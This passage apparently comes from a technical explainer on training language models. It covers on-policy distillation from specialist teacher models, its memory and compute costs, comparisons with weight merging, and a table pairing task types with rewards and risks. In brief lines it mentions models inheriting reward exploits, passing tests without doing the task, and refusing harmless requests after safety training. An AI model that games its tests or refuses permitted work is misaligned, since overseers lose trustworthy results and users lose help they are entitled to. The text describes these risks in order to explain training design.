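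DeepSeek-V4 follows the same pattern. It trains each specialist with SFT and GRPO, then replaces the mixed stage of reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation. It also trains separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning, using different length penalties.

Separate runs avoid some of the compromises that DeepSeek had to make with R1. A specialist trained on a preference reward can stop after a few hundred steps, before over-optimisation begins, while a mathematics specialist trains for thousands. The developer can also retrain one specialist without retraining the others. However, the student learns whatever its teachers do, including any exploits they picked up from a faulty reward. Some prompts may also belong to more than one domain, such as a request to explain a program kindly to a beginner. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* notes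 that developers have to decide which teacher is relevant, how much weight to give it and how to resolve conflicts.

Projects differ in how much of the teacher's output they use. Xiaomi's formula uses only the probability of the token that the student wrote, while DeepSeek-V4 compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary. For a model with four specialist teachers, *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a compromise that keeps the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and combines the rest into one category. It also uses KL(π_teacher ‖ π), the reversed form of the divergence, which strongly penalises the student for giving low probability to tokens the teacher would often write.

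According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), Xiaomi's later MiMo-V2.5 uses a frozen copy of the student as one of its teachers. The copy is used for prompts on which the other teachers would push the student toward outputs unfamiliar to it, so it partly replaces the reference model traditionally used to limit drift.

### What distillation costs

Distillation adds to the cost of reinforcement learning, because every specialist still needs its own training run. The final stage is comparatively efficient, because the teacher gives feedback on every token of a 10,000-token response, while a pass-or-fail check gives one result for the whole response. If this stage uses no outcome reward, it also needs no answer keys, tests or graders, although agents still need environments to act in.

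Adding teachers doesn't increase the computing needed to score a batch, because each response goes to only one teacher. Memory is a bigger problem. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes twelve teachers with 250 billion parameters each, which would take up 6,000 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. The developers keep one teacher on the GPUs and copies of all twelve in ordinary memory, swapping teachers in when needed. They group responses by teacher to reduce swaps.

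On-policy distillation may not always be worth this trouble. The simplest alternative is to merge the specialists' weights. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites one study in which merging recovered most of the gains and well-tuned distillation on fixed responses matched the on-policy method. Another study found that an equally weighted merge of text specialists closed less than half of the gap to the teachers, and a third found that on-policy distillation worked better than averaging weights for video models.

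The paper's experiments combine merging with on-policy distillation, using specialists that handle other media as well as text. Merging closed 67% of the gap between the base model and the teachers, and distillation was then used to reduce the remaining gap. Starting from a merged model could therefore shorten the distillation stage, though how well merging works seems to depend on the specialists.

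### Matching rewards to tasks

The table lists a suitable reward for each common type of task, with its main cost and risk. A project that trains specialist models can choose a reward for each one, while a single mixed run has to balance several.

| Task | Suitable reward | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a short answer | Answer check, with a model for unusual answer formats | Generating long responses | Rejecting correct answers |
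| Formal proofs | Proof checker | Translating problems into formal statements | A statement that doesn't match the problem |
| Short programs | Tests | Writing thorough tests and running code safely | Wrong programs that pass |
| Precise instructions | Program for each constraint, plus a measure of quality | Writing the checks | Obeying the constraint with a poor response |
| Software and other agent tasks | Tests in a realistic environment | Environments and long rollouts | Passing the tests without doing the task |
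| Medical, legal or financial questions | Rubric applied by a language model | Expert criteria and grading | Important errors that the rubric omits |
| General chat | Reward model trained on the policy's own responses, or rubrics | Fresh comparisons or grading | Over-optimisation |
| Creative writing | Human examples and a short run with a reward model | Skilled human judgement | Repetitive or formulaic writing |
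| Safety | Explicit rules applied by a language model, plus a helpfulness reward | Writing and updating the rules | Refusing harmless requests |
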